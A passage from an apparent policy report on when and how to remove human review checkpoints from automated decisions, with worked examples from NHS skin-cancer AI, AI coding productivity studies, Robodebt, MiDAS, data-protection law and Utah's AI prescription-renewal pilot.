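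Until March 2026, NICE listed a third essential gap, the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists who assess photographs. It now classes this comparison as evidence that would support a decision but is not essential. It describes the existing evidence on the comparison as good but indirect. The change is a weakness for a performance case because the company could fill both remaining essential gaps without showing that DERM misses no more cancers than the dermatologists it replaces. The same plan still lists diagnostic accuracy as essential in its minimum standards for new products.

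NICE suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that don't, or comparing the same hospitals before and after they adopt it. Neither design assigns hospitals at random, so those that adopt DERM may have different patients or worse staff shortages, and statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. If the trusts in South East England started using DERM in a random order, the rollout could provide a fairer comparison.

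These studies also need a way to find cancers in patients whom DERM discharged. In North West England, reviewers found the four cancers that DERM missed. Without that review, the cancers would have been found only if the patients had sought help again. NICE names the national cancer registry as a possible data source. Linking DERM's discharges to it would reveal later diagnoses at any hospital in England, though slow-growing cancers might not appear there for years.

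NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second reading by a clinician. Hospitals can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but the advice doesn't specify a number of cases or a maximum error rate. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the initial period as a time for staff to learn to take good photographs and apply the rules on which lesions are suitable. This is sensible because DERM's accuracy depends on the images, but a hospital could also set a numerical test.

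Suppose a hospital has clinicians check 1,000 of DERM's proposed discharges. At the company's figure of one cancer in 200, about five of these patients would have cancer. The hospital could decide in advance to keep the second reading if it found ten or more cancers. If the company's figure were correct, the hospital would find that many only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were three times as high, it would find that many 93% of the time, provided that the clinicians and later follow-up found all the cancers.

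NICE and NHS England want a clinician to give a second reading for people with black or brown skin (skin types 5 and 6) throughout the three years. The company's data show no missed cancers in this group, but the numbers are small. Black and Asian patients, who only partly overlap with skin types 5 and 6, account for fewer than one in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, according to figures that stakeholders gave NICE. At that rate, a programme would have to find almost 12,000 cancers to include the 59 needed to show a catch rate of at least 95%. Skin Analytics says the second reading affects only about 2% to 4% of patients, so the NHS can keep it for them while removing most of the other reviews.

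## What evidence shows that the workflow gets faster or cheaper?

NICE also wants to know whether DERM saves the NHS time and money. The number of reviews DERM removes isn't enough to show this, because saving time at one step can slow the next or create extra work for somebody else.

Evidence that a workflow gets faster or cheaper needs to include total time, as well as the labour time people spend on an item and the queueing time before they start. Total time runs from the request to a usable result, including any time spent correcting mistakes. Removing a checkpoint nearly always reduces the reviewer's labour time, but it may leave total time unchanged.

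### Bottlenecks and the critical path

Suppose a manager at a small lender takes ten minutes to approve a loan, but each application waits two days before the manager gets to it. An outside firm must also check the applicant's identity. How much time the lender would save by removing the approval depends on whether the two steps run one after the other or at the same time.

| Order of the steps | Total time with approval | Total time without it | Time saved |
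|---|---|---|---|
| A three-day identity check, then approval | 5 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| A three-day identity check alongside approval | 3 days | 3 days | None |
| A 1.5-day identity check alongside approval | 2 days | 1.5 days | Half a day |

The manager saves ten minutes in every row of the table, but the applicant gets an answer sooner only if the lender shortens the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps. In the first row, the lender could save the same two days by starting the approval during the identity check instead of removing the approval.

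Similarly, removing a review raises output only if the review is the slowest step. Suppose one team can prepare 60 items a day, reviewers can check 50 and another team can install 40. Removing the review leaves output at 40 a day, and more items wait for installation. If the reviewers could check only 30, removing the review would raise output, but only to 40, because installation would then be the slowest step. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies this principle, from Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, to programming, where writing code faster doesn't help if review is the slowest step.

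Removing a checkpoint can also speed up work that never went through it, because the reviewer has more time for other reviews. Suppose a reviewer is busy 90% of the time and spends a third of those hours on routine items. If those items no longer need review, the reviewer is busy only 60% of the time. In a simple queueing model, the average wait for the remaining ten-minute reviews falls from 90 minutes to 15. A team that timed only the routine items would miss this benefit.

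The average completion time can fall even when the few people affected by errors wait longer. If removing the checkpoint saves two days on every item but lets through six more errors per 1,000 items, and each error takes 20 days to correct, the average item still arrives almost 1.9 days sooner. The median item arrives two days sooner, but six people per 1,000 wait about 18 days longer. A team should report the completion time for the slowest 1% of items as well as the average.

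### Net savings

Suppose a team handles 1,000 items a week and each review takes six minutes. The reviews take 100 hours a week, and anyone proposing to remove them will probably count all 100 as savings. But if the reviewers also stop six errors a week, and each error takes ten hours longer to correct after it has taken effect, removing the reviews adds 60 hours of work a week. Auditing a 5% sample adds another five.

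| Effect of removal | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|
| No more reviews | 100 |
| Six more escaped errors | −60 |
| Audit of 50 items | −5 |
| Net saving | 35 |

The net saving is about a third of the headline figure, and it would disappear if each escaped error took about 16 extra hours to correct instead of ten. But removing the checkpoint means reviewers no longer stop correct items. If they had been stopping 20 a week, and each took half an hour to sort out, the net saving would rise to 45 hours.

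Removing a checkpoint can save hours and still raise costs. If reviewers cost £30 an hour and the engineers who correct errors cost £60, the team in the table saves £2,850 a week on reviewing, after paying for the audit, but spends £3,600 on corrections. Its weekly costs rise by £750 even though it works 35 fewer hours.

Managers also need the net figure before they change staffing. At 40 hours a week, 100 hours is two and a half full-time jobs, while 35 hours is less than one. A manager who cut two and a half jobs would leave the remaining staff with 65 hours of extra work.

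One week's results are weak evidence of whether removing the checkpoint saves time. If removing it lets through an average of six more errors a week, about one week in 12 will have ten or more extra errors by chance. The team would lose time in those weeks even though the change saves time on average.

### What the evidence must contain

- A baseline from before the change. The team should record labour, queueing and total time while the checkpoint is still there, because people's memories of how long things used to take are a poor substitute.
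- A comparison group or a staggered rollout. Work can speed up because demand has fallen or staff have gained experience. If offices drop the checkpoint in a random order, the team can compare those that have dropped it with those that haven't yet.
- Finished outcomes. A lender should count loans paid out, and a help desk should count problems solved. The 25% rise in pull requests among users of Claude Code's auto mode is a measure of activity.
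- Rework and complaints. These need a number as well as a share. If output doubles and 5% of items still need correcting, staff have twice as many corrections to make.
- Work moved to other people. The AITIC trial cut radiologists' readings by almost two thirds, but it also recalled about 220 more women, who all needed further tests. Records of reading time alone would show only the saving.
- Enough time for late errors to appear. An error in a tax calculation may not surface until the end of the year, long after the team has recorded the time saved.

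The first week after removal can be especially misleading because the backlog clears. If 200 items arrive each working day and wait two days for review, about 400 are waiting at any time. When the checkpoint is removed, all 400 can move on at once. If later steps can handle the extra items, the team finishes 1,400 that week instead of 1,000, a 40% rise. The next week it finishes 1,000 again, because no more items are arriving than before.

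### More code and less review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

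The study has a long baseline and a comparison group. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 among all developers at once, and it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole increase would have appeared to come from AI.

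The study provides less evidence about rework. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its previous level. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their previous level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. The study found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but it could not rule out harm to quality because its measures miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

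Reviewers could not keep up with the new code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers checked 84% of pull requests. The company had in effect removed a human checkpoint from many changes, although its official measure of success did not show this.

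Skipping human review made the company faster. Its 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in 2026 as more changes went through without a person's comments. But for changes that a person commented on, the 90th-percentile time was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge in code.

An average can fall in this way even if every kind of work takes as long as before. Suppose carefully reviewed changes take 70 hours and all others take five. If the share of carefully reviewed changes falls from 48% to 21%, the average drops from about 36 hours to 19. The changes that skip careful review do arrive sooner, which is a benefit if they didn't need it. But a manager who saw only the average could easily conclude that the reviewers had caught up.

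A count of pull requests leaves out the added spending and working time behind the extra output. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is much less than a programmer's hourly pay but more than ten times the earlier figure. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

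### From code to finished products

Other studies suggest that gains shrink as work moves towards a finished product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their review time was 91% longer, and they had 9% more bugs. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those with high use may have differed in other ways.

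Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied how AI tools affect both coding activity and software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The 180% includes agents that work on their own, and the researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases. At those rates, a team that released software ten times a year would release it 13 times, with 2.4 times as much coding activity.

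Demirer and his co-authors attribute the gap to later steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Removing approval could turn more of the extra code into releases if approval is the slowest of those steps, but if testing is slower, it would mostly lengthen the queue for testing. Part of the gap may be harmless, since developers with more code to release may put more into each release.

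The researchers also found many more new apps in app stores but no matching rise in downloads or reviews. This may be because people have limited time to try new apps, not because the new ones are bad. Either way, a company can't expect its income to grow in line with the number of products it releases.

Early gains may also fade. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that activity in open-source projects rose briefly after they adopted AI and then declined. Bug fixes made up a larger share of changes afterwards, mainly because the total number of changes had fallen. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes another study in which an early gain in speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity. Complex code usually takes longer to change, so a study that stopped after the early gain would miss much of any later slowdown.

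### People's own estimates

People can misjudge whether a change has made them faster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers could use AI for some tasks but not for others. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) but believed it had sped them up. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to measure time directly.

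METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results were uncertain, as each interval includes no change.

METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

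A trial of removing a checkpoint could go wrong in the same way. If staff know that half the items will still wait for review, they may keep urgent items, for which a shorter wait matters most, out of the trial. The team can prevent this by having software assign every item to one workflow or the other as it arrives.

METR's time records also became less reliable when developers worked on something else while an agent finished a task. A task might take three hours from start to finish but only half an hour of the developer's attention. A team that records all three hours as labour will miss most of the labour saving, and one that records half an hour as the total time will promise customers a speed it can't deliver.

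Faster work may also be less valuable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR suggests they may have been thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

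Managers can also act on a saving before anyone has measured it. In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot that asks callers what they need and directs them to a specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. The bank automated part of a service job rather than removing a checkpoint, but in both cases managers have to predict how much work will be left for people.

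According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed that the bot was reducing calls, but union members said calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

In August the bank reversed its decision. It told the news site Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers choose between staying in their jobs, moving to another role and leaving. At the annual meeting in October, one of the workers said that some of the jobs offered back were not the ones people had lost. The chairman then told her, "We made a mistake", Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker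 who lost job to AI*.

The bank's published statement doesn't mention the number of calls. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased. The union says managers also admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The bank's mistake about staffing is certain, but the explanation for it comes from the union and a newspaper.

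Even if calls did rise, the bot may have helped, because they might have risen further without it. The bank could have tested this by sending a random share of callers straight to a person and comparing the staff time each group needed to get their problems solved, including repeat calls. Suppose the bot keeps 2,000 of 10,000 weekly calls away from staff. If half of those customers call again and each repeat call takes staff twice as long as an ordinary one, staff save no time, although the bot's records still show 2,000 calls handled.

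## Which checkpoints should stay even when the averages favour removal?

A workflow can make fewer errors on average without a human checkpoint and still need one. An average doesn't show how bad the worst errors are, who suffers them or whether they can be corrected. Six conditions can outweigh a favourable average: irreversible or very large harm, adverse decisions about individuals, errors concentrated in one group, no way to find out later whether a decision was right, people trying to deceive the system, and no working appeal process. Each condition justifies keeping a human reviewer only if the reviewer reduces the problem, which someone who misses most errors may not do.

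### Irreversible or very large harm

A human checkpoint is worth keeping before a step that can't be undone, such as an amputation, because new information can still change the decision during the pause. A pause matters less before a charge that can be refunded. A firm's records also tend to understate rare large losses, so averages based on them can undervalue a checkpoint that prevents such losses.

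But severe consequences don't make a reviewer better at spotting errors. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Waiting for a person can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a car needed approval before emergency braking.

Making an action reversible often helps more than having a person review it. Suppose a company's software deletes 10,000 customer accounts a year, ten of them by mistake. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes leaves five customers without their data. If the company keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and nine of the ten customers complain in time, only one loses any data. The case for a human checkpoint is strongest where the action can't be made reversible, there is time to check it, and tests show that the reviewer catches errors.

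### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as the present arrangement.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments, and found that the second pilot does several jobs that technology can't yet do as well. One is noticing that a colleague has become ill, which took an average of 90 seconds in a simulation study. Sensors are less accurate, especially when the illness is subtle. The second pilot also checks the first one's actions, whereas a pilot flying alone can only check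 their own. A pilot who has just woken may be impaired for up to 35 minutes, so help could come late in an emergency. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the pilot flying has to stay strapped in.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that safety would be equal. EASA reached the same conclusion for today's cockpits, and said new cockpit technology must first be shown to help in flights with two pilots.

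This does not show that one pilot is more dangerous. Existing rules let pilots nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, and the simulator experiment on sleep found no effect of recent waking on crew performance, though few pilots took part. The researchers also couldn't judge the systems meant to replace the second pilot, because the manufacturers had not provided details of them. A manufacturer could fairly object that the second pilot stays because evidence is missing.

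Crash counts would be a poor source of that evidence because fatal accidents are too rare, as they are with driverless cars. EASA's approach lets engineers test a sensor while the colleague is still there, to find out whether it detects illness as well as the colleague does.

### Adverse decisions about individuals

A refusal or a fraud finding takes something from a particular person, who may have circumstances that the software cannot record. That person also deserves an explanation from somebody who can answer for the decision, even if the software is right more often than an official would be.

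A human signature doesn't guarantee any of this. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, and two insurance underwriters could give the same customer very different prices. A slow, inconsistent human decision may leave someone worse off than a quick automated one.

One answer is one-way removal, in which software can make favourable decisions but only a person can make adverse ones. Canada's immigration department approves routine applications this way. Suppose 1,000 people apply. Software approves 500, five wrongly, and officers decide the other 500. If the officers work the same hours as when they decided all 1,000, they have twice as long for each file, and no one is refused by software alone.

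The sorting still affects applicants whom the software can't approve. In the example, 80% of all applicants qualify, but only 61% of those the officers see do, so officers may become more suspicious. These applicants also wait longer. If the software approves fewer qualified people from one country than from another, the unfairness will show up in waiting times, and a department that checks only its refusals will miss it.

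California applies a similar principle to health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that judgement after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Signing refusals in batches without opening the files would not meet this standard. The law also reserves "a determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, which could be read to include approvals, so its human check is less clearly limited to refusals than the Canadian system's.

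One-way removal works best when a wrong adverse decision does more harm than a wrong favourable one. In cancer screening, a wrong all-clear is the more dangerous mistake. The patient goes home reassured and has no reason to question the result, whereas a person whom an insurer wrongly refuses at least knows about the refusal and can complain.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose that removing a checkpoint cuts the errors among 10,000 people from 200 to 150, but raises them from ten to 30 among a minority of 500 of them. The average improves because the majority gains more than the minority loses, but that does not help the 20 additional people in the minority who suffer an error. If the same group does badly each time it deals with the system, the harm accumulates and may amount to unlawful discrimination.

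Human reviewers can be biased too, and their bias is harder to measure because each of them decides differently. Before keeping reviewers to protect a minority group, the team should check that they make fewer errors than the automated system on that group's cases. If they do, the team can keep them for that group alone, as the NHS does with DERM's second reading for people with black or brown skin. The group may then have to wait longer, and the team has to know who belongs to it.

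### No later way to learn the truth

A human checkpoint may be worth keeping where wrong decisions are rarely discovered. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually, but if a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Software making these decisions could get worse for years without anyone noticing, while a human reviewer might see that its decisions had begun to look strange.

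The missing outcomes also weaken the case for keeping the person, since nobody can show that the person's decisions are right either. Sometimes an organisation can obtain these outcomes. A lender that declines 10,000 applicants could lend to 200 of them chosen at random. If 150 repaid, then about three quarters of the people it declines would probably repay. A parole board can't release dangerous prisoners as an experiment, so it has to rely on independent experts' opinions of the same cases.

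Some questions, such as how much hardship should excuse a late tax payment, depend on values and have no right answer to discover. The case for having a human decide them rests on who has the authority to do so.

### People who try to deceive the system

Tests on past items provide little evidence of how a system will handle items designed to get past it. A system might make no errors on 3,000 ordinary claims and still accept every claim that uses a certain false document. A fraudster who finds that weakness can exploit it thousands of times, but a reviewer who sees the same odd document all day may notice.

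People are also easy to fool, for example with fake invoices, so having a person check every item may add less than having one check a random sample. Suppose inspectors examine 5% of claims at random and recognise 80% of the false ones they see. A fraudster who submits 100 false claims has about a 98% chance of having at least one caught. Random inspection helps less if each claim is under a different name, because catching one may not expose the others. It also does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

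### No working appeal

If nobody reviews a decision before it takes effect, the person affected may have to find any error themselves. For an appeal to work, they must know about the decision, understand the reason for it and be able to get evidence, and somebody must have the power to change the result. If 100 people are wrongly refused, 20 appeal and 15 win, the other 85 are still wrongly refused.

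An appeal that works can be better than routine approval because the reviewer sees only disputed cases, has new evidence and can spend an hour on each. This doesn't hold if the appeal sends the case back to the same software. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), this happens in some Australian government programmes, where a reviewer can order another assessment but the software makes the decision again.

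### Robodebt

Australia's social security law bases benefits on a person's income each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, required employers to provide detailed pay records.

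The scheme now known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and set out to examine 866,857 possible overpayments going back to 2010. The department told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, software divided the employer's pay total evenly across the period and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly declare no income for those fortnights, but the software spreads their earnings evenly over the year, which puts A$1,000 in each fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. The person owes nothing but has to prove it, and may face a 10% penalty.

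It was difficult to prove. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department now wanted evidence from up to five years earlier. It left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact, but the department still expanded the system in September 2016 to 20,000 letters a week. Its staff used to review that many files in a year. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

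Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and let it continue.

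Appeals also failed to stop the scheme. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging couldn't prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two people took it to the Federal Court. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the court approved a settlement with another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

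Two changes caused the harm: the department accepted averaged income as proof of a debt, and it took staff out of most investigations.

| | Staff investigate or take part | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Debt normally needs actual pay records | Before 2015 | Never tried |
| Averaged income is enough | Manual version in 2015, later phases | Online phase from 2016 |

The rule was unlawful whoever applied it. In the manual version of 2015, staff also relied on tax-office data when people didn't reply. BTW Media notes that averaging continued in later phases, even though staff again had a larger role. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and 928,751 in the next two. These are reviews, not wrong debts, but they show that the scheme continued after staff were brought back.

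Removing staff made Robodebt's unlawful rule far more harmful. Staff had asked employers for pay records that would have exposed a false debt, and their limited time had kept the number of investigations down. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission called the removal of people a key factor in the harm. Nobody tried automation with a lawful rule, so it isn't possible to say how much harm each change would have done alone.

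The department also did not achieve the planned savings. It had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and it had overestimated the number and size of the debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review, that the process be explained in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. The experts' access matters most for a fault like income averaging, which was in the rules themselves, because an audit that only checked whether the software had followed those rules would have found almost nothing wrong.

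### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong. That figure covers cases the computer system had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017).

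The accused faced repayment and penalties of up to four times the amount, and many had little chance to defend themselves. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that poor notice prevented people from appealing in time, and that only 8% of appeals ended with a confirmed fraud finding. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so that figure alone would be weak evidence about the other cases, but the state's review later gave almost the same result.

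The agency said that from autumn 2015 employees would double-check the system's findings. It then reviewed about 28,000 more of the old cases. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In August the state announced that it had completed the review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

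Robert Charette's 2018 *IEEE Spectrum* article on MiDAS reports the final results separately for cases with and without staff involvement. Software alone decided 40,195 cases and was wrong in 85% of them. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those findings were wrong. If the two groups of cases were alike, staff involvement roughly halved the error rate. But staff may have seen different kinds of cases, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

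Even 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud, which suggests the method was faulty whether or not a person took part. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two sets of records can't show intent. Restoring the staff check without requiring evidence of intent would have left thousands of people wrongly accused.

### What the law requires

The law sometimes requires human involvement however well the automated system performs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person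 obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore allow an organisation to remove routine review, provided that a human reviewer is available afterwards.

A human signature may not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to assess loan applicants, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation whose staff simply sign off on the outcome set by a score is likely to face the same objection.

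The United Kingdom has relaxed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Under guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewers must weigh a recommendation along with other relevant information, rather than routinely click to approve it, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

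Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design each one so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. It does not generally require a person to approve each output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

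These duties do not apply yet. After a 2026 amendment, the rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Mills notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the oversight duties for Annex III uses are unchanged. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly bought time. McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that companies still don't know who the overseer should be or how to do the job.

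Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal departments, ties the human role to the expected effects of a decision.

| Impact level | Expected effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software may make it |
| II | Likely to be reversible and short-term | Software may make it |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make it |
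| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make it |

Greater accuracy alone doesn't move a system from level III to level II, so a department can't use a low error rate to avoid the requirement. The weak point is that departments assess their own systems with a questionnaire, and an official who thinks of a wrong benefit decision as money to repay later may overlook the eviction it causes in the meantime.

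### When oversight doesn't work

Evidence that reviewers perform badly can support removing them and letting the software decide. It can also support the opposite conclusion, that the agency may not be justified in using the software at all, as Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Many allow a risky algorithm on the understanding that a person will catch its mistakes. But research suggests that people usually can't do this reliably, so these policies give the public a false sense of security and let agencies blame front-line workers for faults in systems that senior officials chose. Green would therefore make agencies justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to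 approve the plan. If the oversight is necessary but doesn't work, the agency shouldn't automate the decision.

But refusing to automate leaves people deciding unaided, and they also do harm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) examined New York City judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial. It estimated that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, counting failure to appear in court as a crime. This was a simulation, and nobody knows for certain what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, rejecting the algorithm because judges would oversee it badly means keeping many people in jail unnecessarily.

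Green's test allows for this, because an agency could use such evidence to justify the algorithm. The comparison also has to account for scale, because a careless official can harm only as many people as they have time to deal with, while Robodebt sent out a year's worth of investigations every week. An agency should therefore compare both the error rate and the number of people harmed under the old process, automation with the reviewers it will actually have, and automation without them. Robodebt would have failed before that comparison, since no reviewer could have made averaged income lawful proof of a debt.

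## How can a checkpoint be removed in stages and restored?

An organisation may be wrong to remove a checkpoint even with good evidence, so it makes sense to reduce the review in stages. This limits how many people a mistake can harm before somebody notices. The organisation also needs a way to restore the checkpoint, because systems and their inputs change after testing.

### Four stages

| Stage | What the person does | What happens to a wrong answer |
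|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Decides every case without seeing the system's answer | Nobody acts on it |
| Approval of every case | Checks each answer before it takes effect | It takes effect only if the person misses it |
| Review afterwards | Checks each answer soon after it takes effect | It takes effect, but the person may be able to correct it |
| Audit sample | Checks a random share of answers afterwards | It usually stands unless somebody complains |

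While the system runs silently, its decisions can be compared with the person's. Having a reviewer approve every case then shows how the system performs with real users. People still wait for a reviewer in both stages, so the workflow saves time only once review happens after the decision.

Before starting, the organisation should write down which results allow it to move to the next stage, which require it to return to an earlier one, and who decides. Otherwise a team can take a few good months as proof that the checkpoint is unnecessary and dismiss a bad month as bad luck.

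### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah launched the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. Doctronic's system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

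The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's October 2025 agreement with the company covers 192 drugs. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The listed drugs still vary a lot in risk. They include melatonin and vitamins, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

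| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

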